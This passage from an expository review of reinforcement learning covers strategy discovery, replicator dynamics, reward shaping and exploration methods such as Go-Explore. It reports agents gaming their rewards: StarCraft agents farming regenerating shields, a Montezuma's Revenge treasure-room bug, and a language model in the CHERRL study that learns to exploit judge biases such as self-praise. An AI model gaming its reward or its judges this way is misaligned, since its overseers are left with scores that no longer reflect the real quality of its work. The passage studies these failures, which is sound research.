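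The new reward also had loopholes. When Pleines and colleagues made it ten times larger and fixed every attempt at 81,920 steps, the agent still reached Cerulean City, but it avoided battles and menus to save steps for collecting coordinates.

### Whether some strategies are simple in any language

One might object that obviousness can't be as relative as this, because "keep going right" seems a simpler plan than a jumble of 60 different presses, whoever is looking at it. A mathematical theory supports this intuition. It defines the complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If we choose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, a particular program of K bits has a probability of 2⁻ᴷ. Simple strings are then more probable, so obviousness would seem to be a property of the strategy itself.

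A string's complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that the complexity of any string in U differs from its complexity in V by at most c bits. The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in U that runs programs written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for a string x makes a U program that prints x. This adds only the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes complexity as universal because any universal computer gives roughly the same measure of it.

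But "roughly" allows for a large difference when the strings are short. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Andrei Kolmogorov, another founder of the theory, who expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits. For a text as long as *War and Peace*, he thought this was close enough to treat the complexity as practically a single number. Strategies in a simple game are much shorter. If the game has four buttons, each press takes 2 bits to write down, so 120 bits are enough to list any sequence of 60 presses. A difference of 200 bits between languages would be larger than that entire list.

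A difference of c bits can change a strategy's probability by a factor of 2ᶜ, which is about 10³⁰ when c is 100. The constant can also reverse the order of two strategies. Changing the language can shift their complexities by up to c bits each in opposite directions, so the simpler strategy in one language is guaranteed to be simpler in the other only if the gap between them is more than 2c bits.

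*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a general-purpose machine designed so that a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given sequence, there is a machine on which that sequence has the lowest possible complexity. A defender of the objection can fairly reply that nobody would use such machines, but the difference between a person and a newly initialised network does not depend on a contrived example. A person can describe a plan as "climb the ladder", while the network starts with pixels and button presses and has no concept of a ladder. An interpreter that translated the person's description into the network's terms would have to include much of what the person knows about ladders.

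The objection also fails for the simplest agent, which presses one of four buttons at random each time. It is exactly as likely to press "right" 60 times in a row as to produce any other sequence of 60 presses. "Right, 60 times" is short in any ordinary language, but this agent doesn't choose plans by the length of their descriptions, so the shortness doesn't raise q.

In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Ray Solomonoff lists subjectivity, the need for a point of view, as one of the four features of his measure of probability. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues more generally that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. For any predictor that a computer can run, he constructs a pattern it will never learn. At each step, a second program calculates the predictor's probabilities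 and continues the pattern with an outcome whose probability is a half or less.

A simpler version of this applies to strategies. An optimiser has to divide a total probability of 1 among the 4⁶⁰ possible sequences of 60 presses, so at least one sequence gets 7.5 × 10⁻³⁷ or less. Training can move probability to more useful sequences, but it can't make all of them likely. The objection is still right that any two reasonable describers will largely agree about very large differences in complexity, and that people and networks share some biases, such as generalising between things that look alike. But neither is enough to make stairs obvious to an agent that has never used them.

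### Measuring obviousness separately from success

Researchers have to estimate q without looking at which strategy eventually won. If the only evidence for a high q were that the optimiser had found the strategy, the definition would be useless, because calling the strategy obvious would only restate that the optimiser found it.

Researchers can often calculate how likely a policy network is to produce a particular strategy. The network gives a probability for each action, so in a deterministic game the probability of a whole sequence is the product of its actions' probabilities. The search methods of Orseau and colleagues take these probabilities as input before the search has found anything. They tested two of the methods on 1,000 levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, using a network they had already trained.

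Researchers can rarely add up every sequence that carries out a strategy. They can instead stop the training, run the policy many times and count how often it attempts the strategy, including the attempts that fail. If the strategy never appears in N independent rollouts, they can be about 95 per cent confident that q is below 3/N, which is 3 in 10,000 for 10,000 rollouts. This is too coarse for very rare strategies, because even a q of 1 in a million gives an optimiser a good chance of trying the strategy over a long training run.

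Dubey and colleagues made a comparable measurement on people. Nearly everyone who played the original game reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did when plain blocks replaced the objects. This measures what people tried first, separately from how quickly they finished. The masking is also an experiment on q, because it changed what players were likely to try without changing the rewards or the shortest route. If obviousness simply meant success, it would give no reason to predict that changing the key's appearance would slow players down.

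One remaining difficulty is that q depends on what we count as the same strategy. Any one exact sequence of 60 presses by the random agent had a probability of 7.5 × 10⁻³⁷, but the agent had a 7 per cent chance of producing some sequence that got far enough to the right. Researchers could make almost any strategy look obvious or obscure by defining it after seeing the result, so they have to define it beforehand and use the same definition for p and q.

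The other difficulty is that people tend to estimate p in hindsight. A designer who has just watched a robot slide along on its hips can't easily judge how likely she was to think of it. A better method would be to ask several designers, before training starts, to list the strategies they expect. Metoyer's registered predictions come close, but most concern how often something will happen rather than which strategies an agent might try.

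Even with a perfect measurement of q, we could predict only whether an optimiser is likely to try a strategy, not whether it would adopt it. Nearly all of Metoyer's DoorKey agents with the free reset reached the goal by chance at some point, so their failure to learn the task must have come from what happened afterwards.

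## How early reward favours some strategies over others

After an optimiser tries a strategy, whether it uses that strategy more depends on how the reward compares with those of the other strategies it is trying at the time. A mediocre strategy that is already common can hold back a much better one that is rare.

### How an update moves probability

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO, are policy-gradient methods. In the simplest version, the algorithm gives each rollout in a batch a weight equal to its reward minus the batch's average reward. It then makes the rollout's actions more probable if the weight is positive and less probable if it is negative.

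Suppose seven of eight rollouts earn 1 point and the eighth earns 2. The average is 1.125, so the eighth rollout has a weight of +0.875 and the others have −0.125 each. The common strategy loses probability even though it earned points. If all eight had earned the same reward, every weight would be zero and the policy would not change.

We can work out where repeated updates lead by idealising them. Let pᵢ be the probability of strategy i, rᵢ its expected reward, and r̄ the average reward under the current policy. Suppose each probability grows in proportion to its own size and to its strategy's advantage over the average:

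dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Evolutionary game theorists call this the replicator equation. Dividing by pᵢ shows that the logarithm of pᵢ grows at the rate rᵢ − r̄. For any two strategies i and j, the average cancels out when we subtract one growth rate from the other, so the logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ grows at the constant rate rᵢ − rⱼ. It follows that

pᵢ(t) ∝ pᵢ(0) exp(rᵢt)

where we divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Time t is the step size multiplied by the number of updates. With a step size of 0.01, for example, t = 1 is 100 updates.

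The law assumes that the optimiser takes very small steps and chooses from a fixed list of strategies whose rewards don't change. It also assumes that making one strategy more probable affects the others only by taking probability from them, and that the optimiser has access to the expected reward of every strategy, including ones it has never sampled. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that under these assumptions the law holds exactly for an optimiser that follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities.

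In another experiment, a language model was built to have a roughly fixed list of strategies. It was trained to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. At first the model picked each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, it almost always answered as Alice, and its accuracy on label B fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions were the same. The reward had changed which strategy the model used but left the strategies much as they were.

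If three strategies start with probabilities of about 0.99, 0.01 and 10⁻⁶ and earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the second overtakes the first when exp(t) reaches 0.99/0.01 = 99, at t ≈ 4.6. The third overtakes the second when exp(t) reaches 0.01/10⁻⁶ = 10,000, at t ≈ 9.2.

| t | First strategy (reward 1) | Second strategy (reward 2) | Third strategy (reward 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
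| 4.6 | 49.6% | 49.9% | 0.5% |
| 6.9 | 8.3% | 83.4% | 8.3% |
| 9.2 | 0.5% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 12 | 0.004% | 5.8% | 94.2% |

Someone who stopped training at t = 5 would see a clearly improved policy that still chose the best strategy less than 1 per cent of the time.

### What the law leaves out

A real optimiser learns about a strategy only by sampling it. If each update uses 64 rollouts, a strategy with a probability of one in a million first turns up after about 15,600 updates on average, provided its probability does not fall in the meantime. Under the law, with a step size of 0.01, the third strategy overtakes the second at update 920. If the third strategy stayed at its starting probability, the optimiser would have about a 6 per cent chance of sampling it at least once by then.

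Its probability may well fall. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, study GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each rollout with a group of others on the same task. They consider tasks on which an answer is either right or wrong. If a rollout succeeds with probability μ, and succeeds by one particular rare strategy with probability τ, then the chance that a group of N rollouts changes the policy without including the rare strategy is

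(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare strategy is absent. The other two subtract the cases in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because those cases change nothing. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the result is 49 per cent for groups of 2, 92 per cent for groups of 8, 53 per cent for groups of 64 and under 1 per cent for groups of 512. Middle-sized groups are the worst for the rare strategy, because very small groups often change nothing and very large ones usually include it.

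This kind of update makes the correct answers that were sampled more likely. Plyusov and colleagues prove that the probability of the unsampled correct answers can then fall while the total probability of correct answers rises. They simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. Total success rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes the policy came to favour a small subset of the correct actions.

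The ordinary policy gradient departs from the idealised law even with perfect information about every reward. Suppose the policy keeps one adjustable score for each strategy and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the gradient then changes each score at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Under the idealised law, the rate would be rᵢ − r̄. The extra factor of pᵢ means that a rare strategy's score barely changes, however good the strategy is.

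Under the ordinary gradient, the second strategy in the three-strategy example overtakes the first at t ≈ 54, but the third does not overtake the second until t ≈ 1.65 billion, as calculated from the equations that Barzdukas and colleagues derive for this case. In between, the third strategy's probability rises to about 5 in a million and then drops below 1 in a billion, although it earns more than the average throughout. Step sizes are not directly comparable between the ordinary gradient and the idealised law, but the ratios of crossing times are. The second crossing takes about 30 million times as long as the first under the ordinary gradient, compared with twice as long under the idealised law.

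Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the same slowness in a coin-matching game. The learner wins a round by matching its opponent's coin, which shows heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the ordinary policy gradient has made tails so improbable that the learner is slow to return to it. Hedge, an algorithm that follows the idealised law in discrete steps, recovers quickly. When the researchers add a third option that always loses, the policy gradient's shortfall from the best fixed choice grows in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's stays constant.

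Estimating the idealised update from the actions an agent happened to take requires dividing by the probability of each action, which produces huge adjustments when a rare action turns up. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this division cancels out in the ordinary update, so it varies less from batch to batch.

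The extra factor also matters when two strategies tie. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two strategies share the highest reward and worse ones exist, the ordinary gradient widens any initial lead one has over the other. Suppose the tied strategies start at 2 per cent and 1 per cent, and a worse one has the other 97. By the time the worse strategy has fallen to 50 per cent, the ratio between the tied strategies has grown from 2:1 to 6:1, whereas under the idealised law it would have stayed at 2:1.

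This may be part of why agents on the Boat Race board settle into stepping back and forth, which earns the same reward as sailing laps but takes fewer correct moves to start. It can't be the whole explanation, because Rainbow, which is not a policy-gradient method, settled into the same loop. The proof also treats each strategy's score as separate, whereas a network's parameters affect many strategies at once.

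### Why rewards for partial progress create loops

An untrained agent often finishes a task too rarely to learn from a reward for finishing it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps along the way, which is called reward shaping. Early strategies then earn different amounts of reward, so training can reinforce the higher-scoring ones from the first few batches.

Rewarding an agent for a step also rewards it for repeating that step. If undoing the step loses less reward than taking it earned, the agent can keep earning reward by doing and undoing it for as long as the attempt lasts. This loop is also easy to learn gradually, because each extra repetition immediately earns a little more.

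Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example of a bicycle on a row of four places leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point. With no time limit or discounting, the bicycle can always score more by making another trip back and forth before reaching the goal.

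Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had run into this problem in 1998 while training a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen quotes their report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Before the StarCraft II agents learned to run out of bounds, they had found a loop of the same kind. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on that set of battles, described it to Dharna and colleagues. The designers rewarded the agents for damage, measured as the hit points or shield points that enemy units lost. Units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. When agents could finish off a Protoss unit, they instead let its shields recover and then damaged them again.

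The reward counted every shield point an enemy lost and subtracted nothing when the point came back. A dead unit has no more shield points to lose, so under this reward the agents were right to keep their enemies alive, and they missed no better-scoring strategy. Samvelyan gives no figures for how much the agents gained or how many training runs this happened in.

### Shaping that pays nothing for a loop

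Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best strategy unchanged. The designer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

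Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which the algorithm multiplies rewards for each step of delay.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Going from A to B to C and back to A earns

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

On a route that ends where it began, every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so shaping adds nothing to the total reward. If the potential rises by 3 with each place along the bicycle's row, a forward move still earns 2 points, but a backward move now loses 4. The round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added shaping.

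With discounting, the extra reward over n steps adds up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and sₙ the state after n steps. If the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as n grows. Every strategy from the same start then receives the same extra total, −Φ(s₀), whether or not it revisits states. The same reasoning applies from any later state s, so shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available there by Φ(s) and doesn't change their ranking.

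The StarCraft designers could have used the negative of the enemy's total hit points and shield points as a potential. Damage would still have earned reward, but each shield point that regenerated would have taken the same amount away. Repeatedly damaging shields and letting them regenerate would then have gained the agent nothing, apart from small effects of discounting.

The theorem protects the best strategy under the original reward, so if that reward already has a loophole, as the CoastRunners score did, potential-based shaping preserves the loophole too. Nor does the theorem guarantee that a learner will find the best strategy, or find it sooner. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that keeps an estimate of each action's value makes exactly the same updates if, instead of using shaping, it starts with the potentials built into its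 estimates. Shaping is therefore like giving the learner an initial guess, which will be bad if the potential is bad. The ideal potential would be the true long-run value of each state, but the learner is still trying to find those values.

Metoyer's hunger reward shows that bounding the total reward can give little protection. It rewarded each fall in discomfort D, which is a change in potential if Φ = −D and nothing is discounted. Agents therefore couldn't collect unlimited reward by repeating a loop, yet nearly all the DoorKey agents with the free reset still failed to learn the task. The reward also didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Without discounting, the theorem requires the same potential, normally zero, wherever an attempt ends, but different strategies could finish with different discomfort, and so with different totals.

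Other additions to a reward can change which strategy is best, although in some tasks they do not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 result covers only potentials that stay fixed over time, Devlin and Kudenko extended it to changing potentials in 2012, and Porteus had described a version of the idea in 1975.

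### Loopholes that training finds late or not at all

Researchers can plant loopholes to see which ones an optimiser misses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CHERRL, an environment built to do this for language models.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. A larger model acted as judge and scored each answer between 0 and 1 against written criteria. The researchers call this score the clean reward. A second judge added 0.5 points whenever it detected a particular irrelevant feature. The researchers tested four of these biases: particular words, a tone marked by blessing phrases, self-praise, and a particular layout. They tried each one on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, which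 made eight settings.

In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the total reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The researchers defined the start of exploitation as the first training step at which the two rewards had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. They tried 12 versions of the thresholds for these conditions and used the step that came up most often.

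They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with success over the first 60 steps, dividing the odds that a successful answer contained the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Tasks | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
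| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model discovers a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany success, because training strengthens the two together. The growth law suggests much the same. If a feature usually comes with worse answers, the lower clean reward offsets part of its half-point bonus, so the feature has a smaller advantage and spreads more slowly.

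The evidence for this is weak. The rank correlation in the table is −0.83, but with only six points, chance alone would produce one at least that strong, positive or negative, about 6 per cent of the time. Both of the very late onsets also come from the same bias.

The pattern looks weaker still in a follow-up that changed the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues write that the relationship held at every size, but in their own figures for the two settings they compared, the setting with the higher odds ratio had the later onset at two of the three sizes. With a bonus of 0.3, the layout bias on VerInstruct had an odds ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, while the words bias on HealthBench had an odds ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133. With a bonus of 1, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and the onsets were at steps 262 and 70. The odds ratio also leaves out how often the model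 initially produces a feature, which should matter too under the growth law.

The biases also differed in how fast they spread after onset. In five of the six settings, use of the feature rose by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 steps. The exception was the layout bias, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. To see why, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature 300 times. It produced the words every time, the tone in 98.67 per cent of attempts and the self-praise in 95 per cent, but the layout in only 66 per cent. A strategy that the model carries out badly a third of the time earns its bonus less reliably, which would slow its growth.

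In the two remaining settings, tone on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, the model never exploited the bias, and the total and clean rewards stayed close together. The tone setting is the clearer example of a missed loophole because the model could produce a blessing phrase almost every time it was asked. Adding one would have raised its score unless the phrase lowered the clean reward by more than half a point, which seems unlikely for most instructions.

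Results from eight settings on one 4-billion-parameter model don't show how often larger models miss loopholes like these. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model hardly ever produced either feature because both were so rare in those kinds of answer. They think much longer training might have uncovered them, but they did not test this.

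## Strategies that are never tried

The features the language model never exploited may have been too rare in its answers for training to reinforce them. Finding a rewarded strategy is even harder on a plateau, where nearby strategies all score the same. Policy-gradient updates then change nothing, so the optimiser can leave the plateau only by luck or by following another signal its designer has added.

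### Guessing a combination

Most learning algorithms search a plateau by random exploration, in which chance decides some or all of the agent's actions. A common form, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. A policy-gradient agent instead draws every action from its policy's probabilities.

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct moves in a row, with two possible moves each time. A wrong move sends the agent back to the start, and only opening the lock earns a reward. If the agent guesses uniformly at random, each attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so it needs about a million attempts on average. Each move added to the sequence doubles that number. An attempt that fails at the last move gets no reward, just like one that fails at the first, so the agent can't tell that it was close.

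Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained a policy-gradient agent on a version of this problem in which a wrong move makes the agent fall off a cliff. The number of steps it needed grew exponentially with the length of the walk. They then started the agent one move from the end of a recorded successful walk. Once it had learned that move, they started it two moves from the end, and so on back to the beginning. The agent never had to guess more than one unknown move, and the number of steps grew only with the square of the length.

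Mountain Car, a standard test problem, is an example of a plateau. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill to the goal, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. At each step the agent can push left, push right or do nothing, and it loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal. If attempts are limited to 200 steps, every failure scores −200, however high the car climbed. Random pushes mostly cancel out, but someone who has used a playground swing might soon think of always pushing in the direction the car is already moving.

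Whether the agent gets stuck also depends on how it learns. Some algorithms keep an estimate of each action's value. If the estimates start at zero, every lost point makes the actions already tried look worse than the untried ones, so the agent tries new actions even though all its attempts have scored the same.

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which an explorer moves through rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. The player then has to go back and open one of two doors. People who see the screen soon guess what the key and the doors are for.

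A random player has to get through all five stages by luck, so its chance of getting the key is the product of five probabilities. If each were 1 in 10, the product would be 1 in 100,000. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps.

Deep Q-learning, or DQN, trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action and usually explores with an ε-greedy policy. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), by Marc Bellemare and colleagues, reports that such an agent had entered only two of the 24 rooms on the first level after 50 million frames of play. *Go-Explore* (2019), by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, reports that DQN and three other well-known algorithms scored 2,500 points or less and never finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames. Human experts average 34,900 points.

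An agent with that much practice can reach the first key by chance. If each action lasts four frames, as is usual in Atari experiments, 50 million frames contain 12.5 million actions, and a purely random player would pick up the key about 25 times. But each reward is followed by another stretch without any, which the agent also has to cross by luck. It also has to repeat all the earlier steps reliably enough to reach that stretch.

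Salimans and Chen's experiment on the full game suggests that exploration was the main obstacle. They used PPO and rewarded only the game score, but moved the starting point backwards through a single recorded game, as in the cliff example. The trained agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the 71,500 in the recording. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), which announced the result, distinguishes finding a rewarded sequence of actions from remembering it and adapting it to similar situations. The recording largely removed the need to find the sequence, and the agent could then learn to remember and adapt it.

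Even so, the learning took 128 graphics processors two weeks, and it was fragile. Some runs failed, and when the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000.

### Rewarding novelty

Researchers can also add a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations the agent has rarely seen. In the simplest version, the program counts the visits N(s) to each state s and gives a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, for example in proportion to 1/√N(s). The bonus for the hundredth visit is then a tenth of the bonus for the first. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that plain counts are of little direct use in large domains. When almost every screen differs slightly from the last, almost every count is zero or one.

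Bellemare and colleagues replaced the counts with estimates from a model of how likely each screen is, so a screen resembling familiar ones counts as partly visited. With this bonus, the DQN agent saw 15 rooms in 50 million frames, compared with two without it. Later bonus methods averaged up to about 11,500 points, and one finished the first level in a tenth of its runs.

Under the usual test conditions, no bonus method had scored above zero on Pitfall, a harder Atari game with 32 rewards scattered over 255 rooms. Many actions in Pitfall lose a few points, and standard algorithms learned to stand still or pace near the start.

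A bonus works only as well as its definition of what is new, as the agent that stayed beside the animated flowers in Pokémon Red showed. Ecoffet and colleagues propose two further reasons why bonuses fail, one of which they call detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one before wandering into the eastern one. By the time it finishes there, its network may have forgotten how to cross the western maze. The bonuses along that route are also used up, so nothing leads the agent back to the unexplored half.

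The other reason is derailment. To explore beyond a distant point it has already reached, an agent first has to return there, but the random actions that algorithms usually add throughout an attempt to help it discover new places can also stop it from getting back. If the route takes 100 exact moves and each has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a wrong one, the agent arrives in 37 per cent of attempts. If the chance is 5 per cent, it arrives in 0.6 per cent of them.

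### How Go-Explore works

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid both problems. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, together with a route to each one. To keep the archive manageable, it groups similar screens into cells. The basic version shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness, and treats screens that then look identical as the same cell. The archive starts with only the opening position, and the program repeats four steps:

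1. It picks a cell from the archive at random, favouring cells that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones.
2. It returns to that cell without exploring, by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, each of which has a 95 per cent chance of repeating the one before.
4. It adds every new cell it reached. If it reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old route.

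With four buttons, repeating actions raises the probability of pressing "right" ten times in a row from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 6.

This stage uses no neural network and produces only fixed lists of button presses, which fail if the game's timing changes at all. A later stage therefore trains a network with PPO, using Salimans and Chen's method of starting near the end of a successful route and working backwards. The game includes random disturbances during this training, so the network has to learn to cope with them.

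In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) improved the method and compared it with earlier algorithms. Some versions used cells based on the explorer's position and room instead of shrunken images. In Montezuma's Revenge, these versions also used the level and the keys held.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
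| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore 2019, shrunken images | 43,763 | No reward found |
| Go-Explore 2019, position-based cells | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore 2020, shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore 2020, position-based cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore 2020, position-based cells, no saved games | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The saved games make this comparison uneven, because most earlier algorithms had to play from the beginning every time and cope with random disturbances throughout training. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison, using a version in which a trained policy walked back to the chosen cell instead of loading it. Its scores were still well above those of earlier algorithms. But this version relied on position-based cells, so its designers had already decided which differences between screens mattered.

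Ecoffet and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, in which a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only for succeeding. PPO never earned a reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based novelty bonus also never earned one, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as many frames. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and the final policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

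### The treasure room

Once Go-Explore could get through the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, it began to exploit a bug. The level ends in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points each appear for a short time before the game moves the player to the next level. A particular sequence of actions keeps the player in the room, and the gems keep appearing. In the 2019 experiments with shrunken images, 57 of 100 runs finished the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the final policies, so the bug did not inflate the scores in the table.

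The standard algorithms had missed both the doors and the bug. They never finished the first level, so they never reached the room where the bug could be triggered. Go-Explore found both while playing the same game for the same score, so the change in exploration explains why one program overlooked an obvious route while another found an obscure loophole. It also shows that a loophole can lie beyond the point where an agent stops improving, so an agent that seems well behaved may not have reached the loophole yet.

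Exploiting the bug was apparently not the best way to score, either. The runs with position-based cells favoured cells on the highest level they had reached, so they spent less time in the treasure rooms. Their best scores came from finishing many levels. These averaged 148,220 at the end of the search, compared with 57,439 for the runs with shrunken images. The position-based runs also explored more efficiently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bug.

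Salimans and Chen's agent is a less certain example. It waited until a key reappeared, then took a different route from the one in the recording. Their paper describes this as a feature of the game they had not known about, but according to the notes published with their code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, it was caused by a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. The agent used a loophole in the environment if the notes are right, but made an ordinary discovery if the key also reappears in the original game.

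Loading saved games can also create loopholes. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that has to cross a busy road and could use a bridge. If the traffic is identical every time, the search will eventually find a way to run between the cars, and will select it because it is shorter. No policy could follow that route reliably in real traffic.

### An opponent that agents had learned to avoid

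An agent can also stop trying a strategy because of what it learned when it was weaker. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A powerful creature called Roshan stays in one place on the map. Killing it helps a team, and experienced human players know when to try.

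Early in training, the agents lost whenever they fought Roshan, so they learned never to approach it. They later became strong enough to win, but they no longer went near it, so they didn't find out. Their early experience was accurate at the time, but it made them unlikely to try the strategy once it became worthwhile.

Berner and colleagues responded by setting Roshan's health to a random value between zero and its full amount in each training game. If every value was equally likely, a team able to do a tenth of the damage needed to kill Roshan at full health would win about one fight in ten. A somewhat stronger team would win more often, so the agents could earn reward for gradual improvement before they were able to beat Roshan at full health.

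The account includes no before-and-after figures for Roshan, so it is hard to say how much this helped. In the same project, the researchers spread the agents across the map by assigning each one to particular paths. They later tested training without these assignments and found little difference.

### What more computing power can buy

OpenAI Five is weaker evidence than it seems that these are problems of scale, which a large enough computer would solve by eventually trying everything. It explored mostly by sampling from its policy, with a small bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable, and beat the world champions after ten months of training on batches of one to three million time steps. But its designers also rewarded it for intermediate results, such as collecting resources, and they considered this important for success. The agents therefore rarely had to cross a long plateau.

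How much extra computing power helps depends on how fast the amount of exploration needed grows. The table gives the calculated average number of steps to open the combination lock, assuming that one success is enough to learn a move and that the archive methods pick a known position uniformly at random, return to it and try one random move.

| Method | 20 moves | 40 moves | Growth with length N |
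|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the start each time | 2.1 million | 2.2 trillion | 2ᴺ |
| Work backwards from a recorded solution | 230 | 860 | N² |
| Keep an archive and load saved positions | 420 | 1,640 | N² |
| Keep an archive and walk back each time | 3,080 | 22,960 | N³ |

With random guessing, a thousand times as much computing power lets the agent open locks only about ten moves longer in the same time. With the other methods, doubling the lock's length multiplies the computation needed by at most about eight. The length of the whole task matters much less than the number of exact moves between one useful signal and the next, so an agent can finish a game lasting thousands of steps and still fail to open a lock that takes 40 moves.

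The archive saves work on the lock because the lock has only one cell for each correct move, but in some other tasks the work can still grow exponentially. If an environment contains 20 doors that can each be open or shut, a program that stores every arrangement as a separate cell has about a million cells to explore. Ecoffet and colleagues met a similar problem in Pitfall. When they doubled the number of brightness levels, the 2019 version found up to 30 rooms instead of 22, but then ran out of memory.

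In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore finished the first level after 58 million frames on average with position-based cells. With shrunken images it took 640 million, and that average leaves out the 43 runs that never finished. Ecoffet and colleagues also found that, in the version without saved games, sampling from the trained policy discovered over four times as many cells as taking random actions, because the policy had to learn to pass each kind of obstacle only once.

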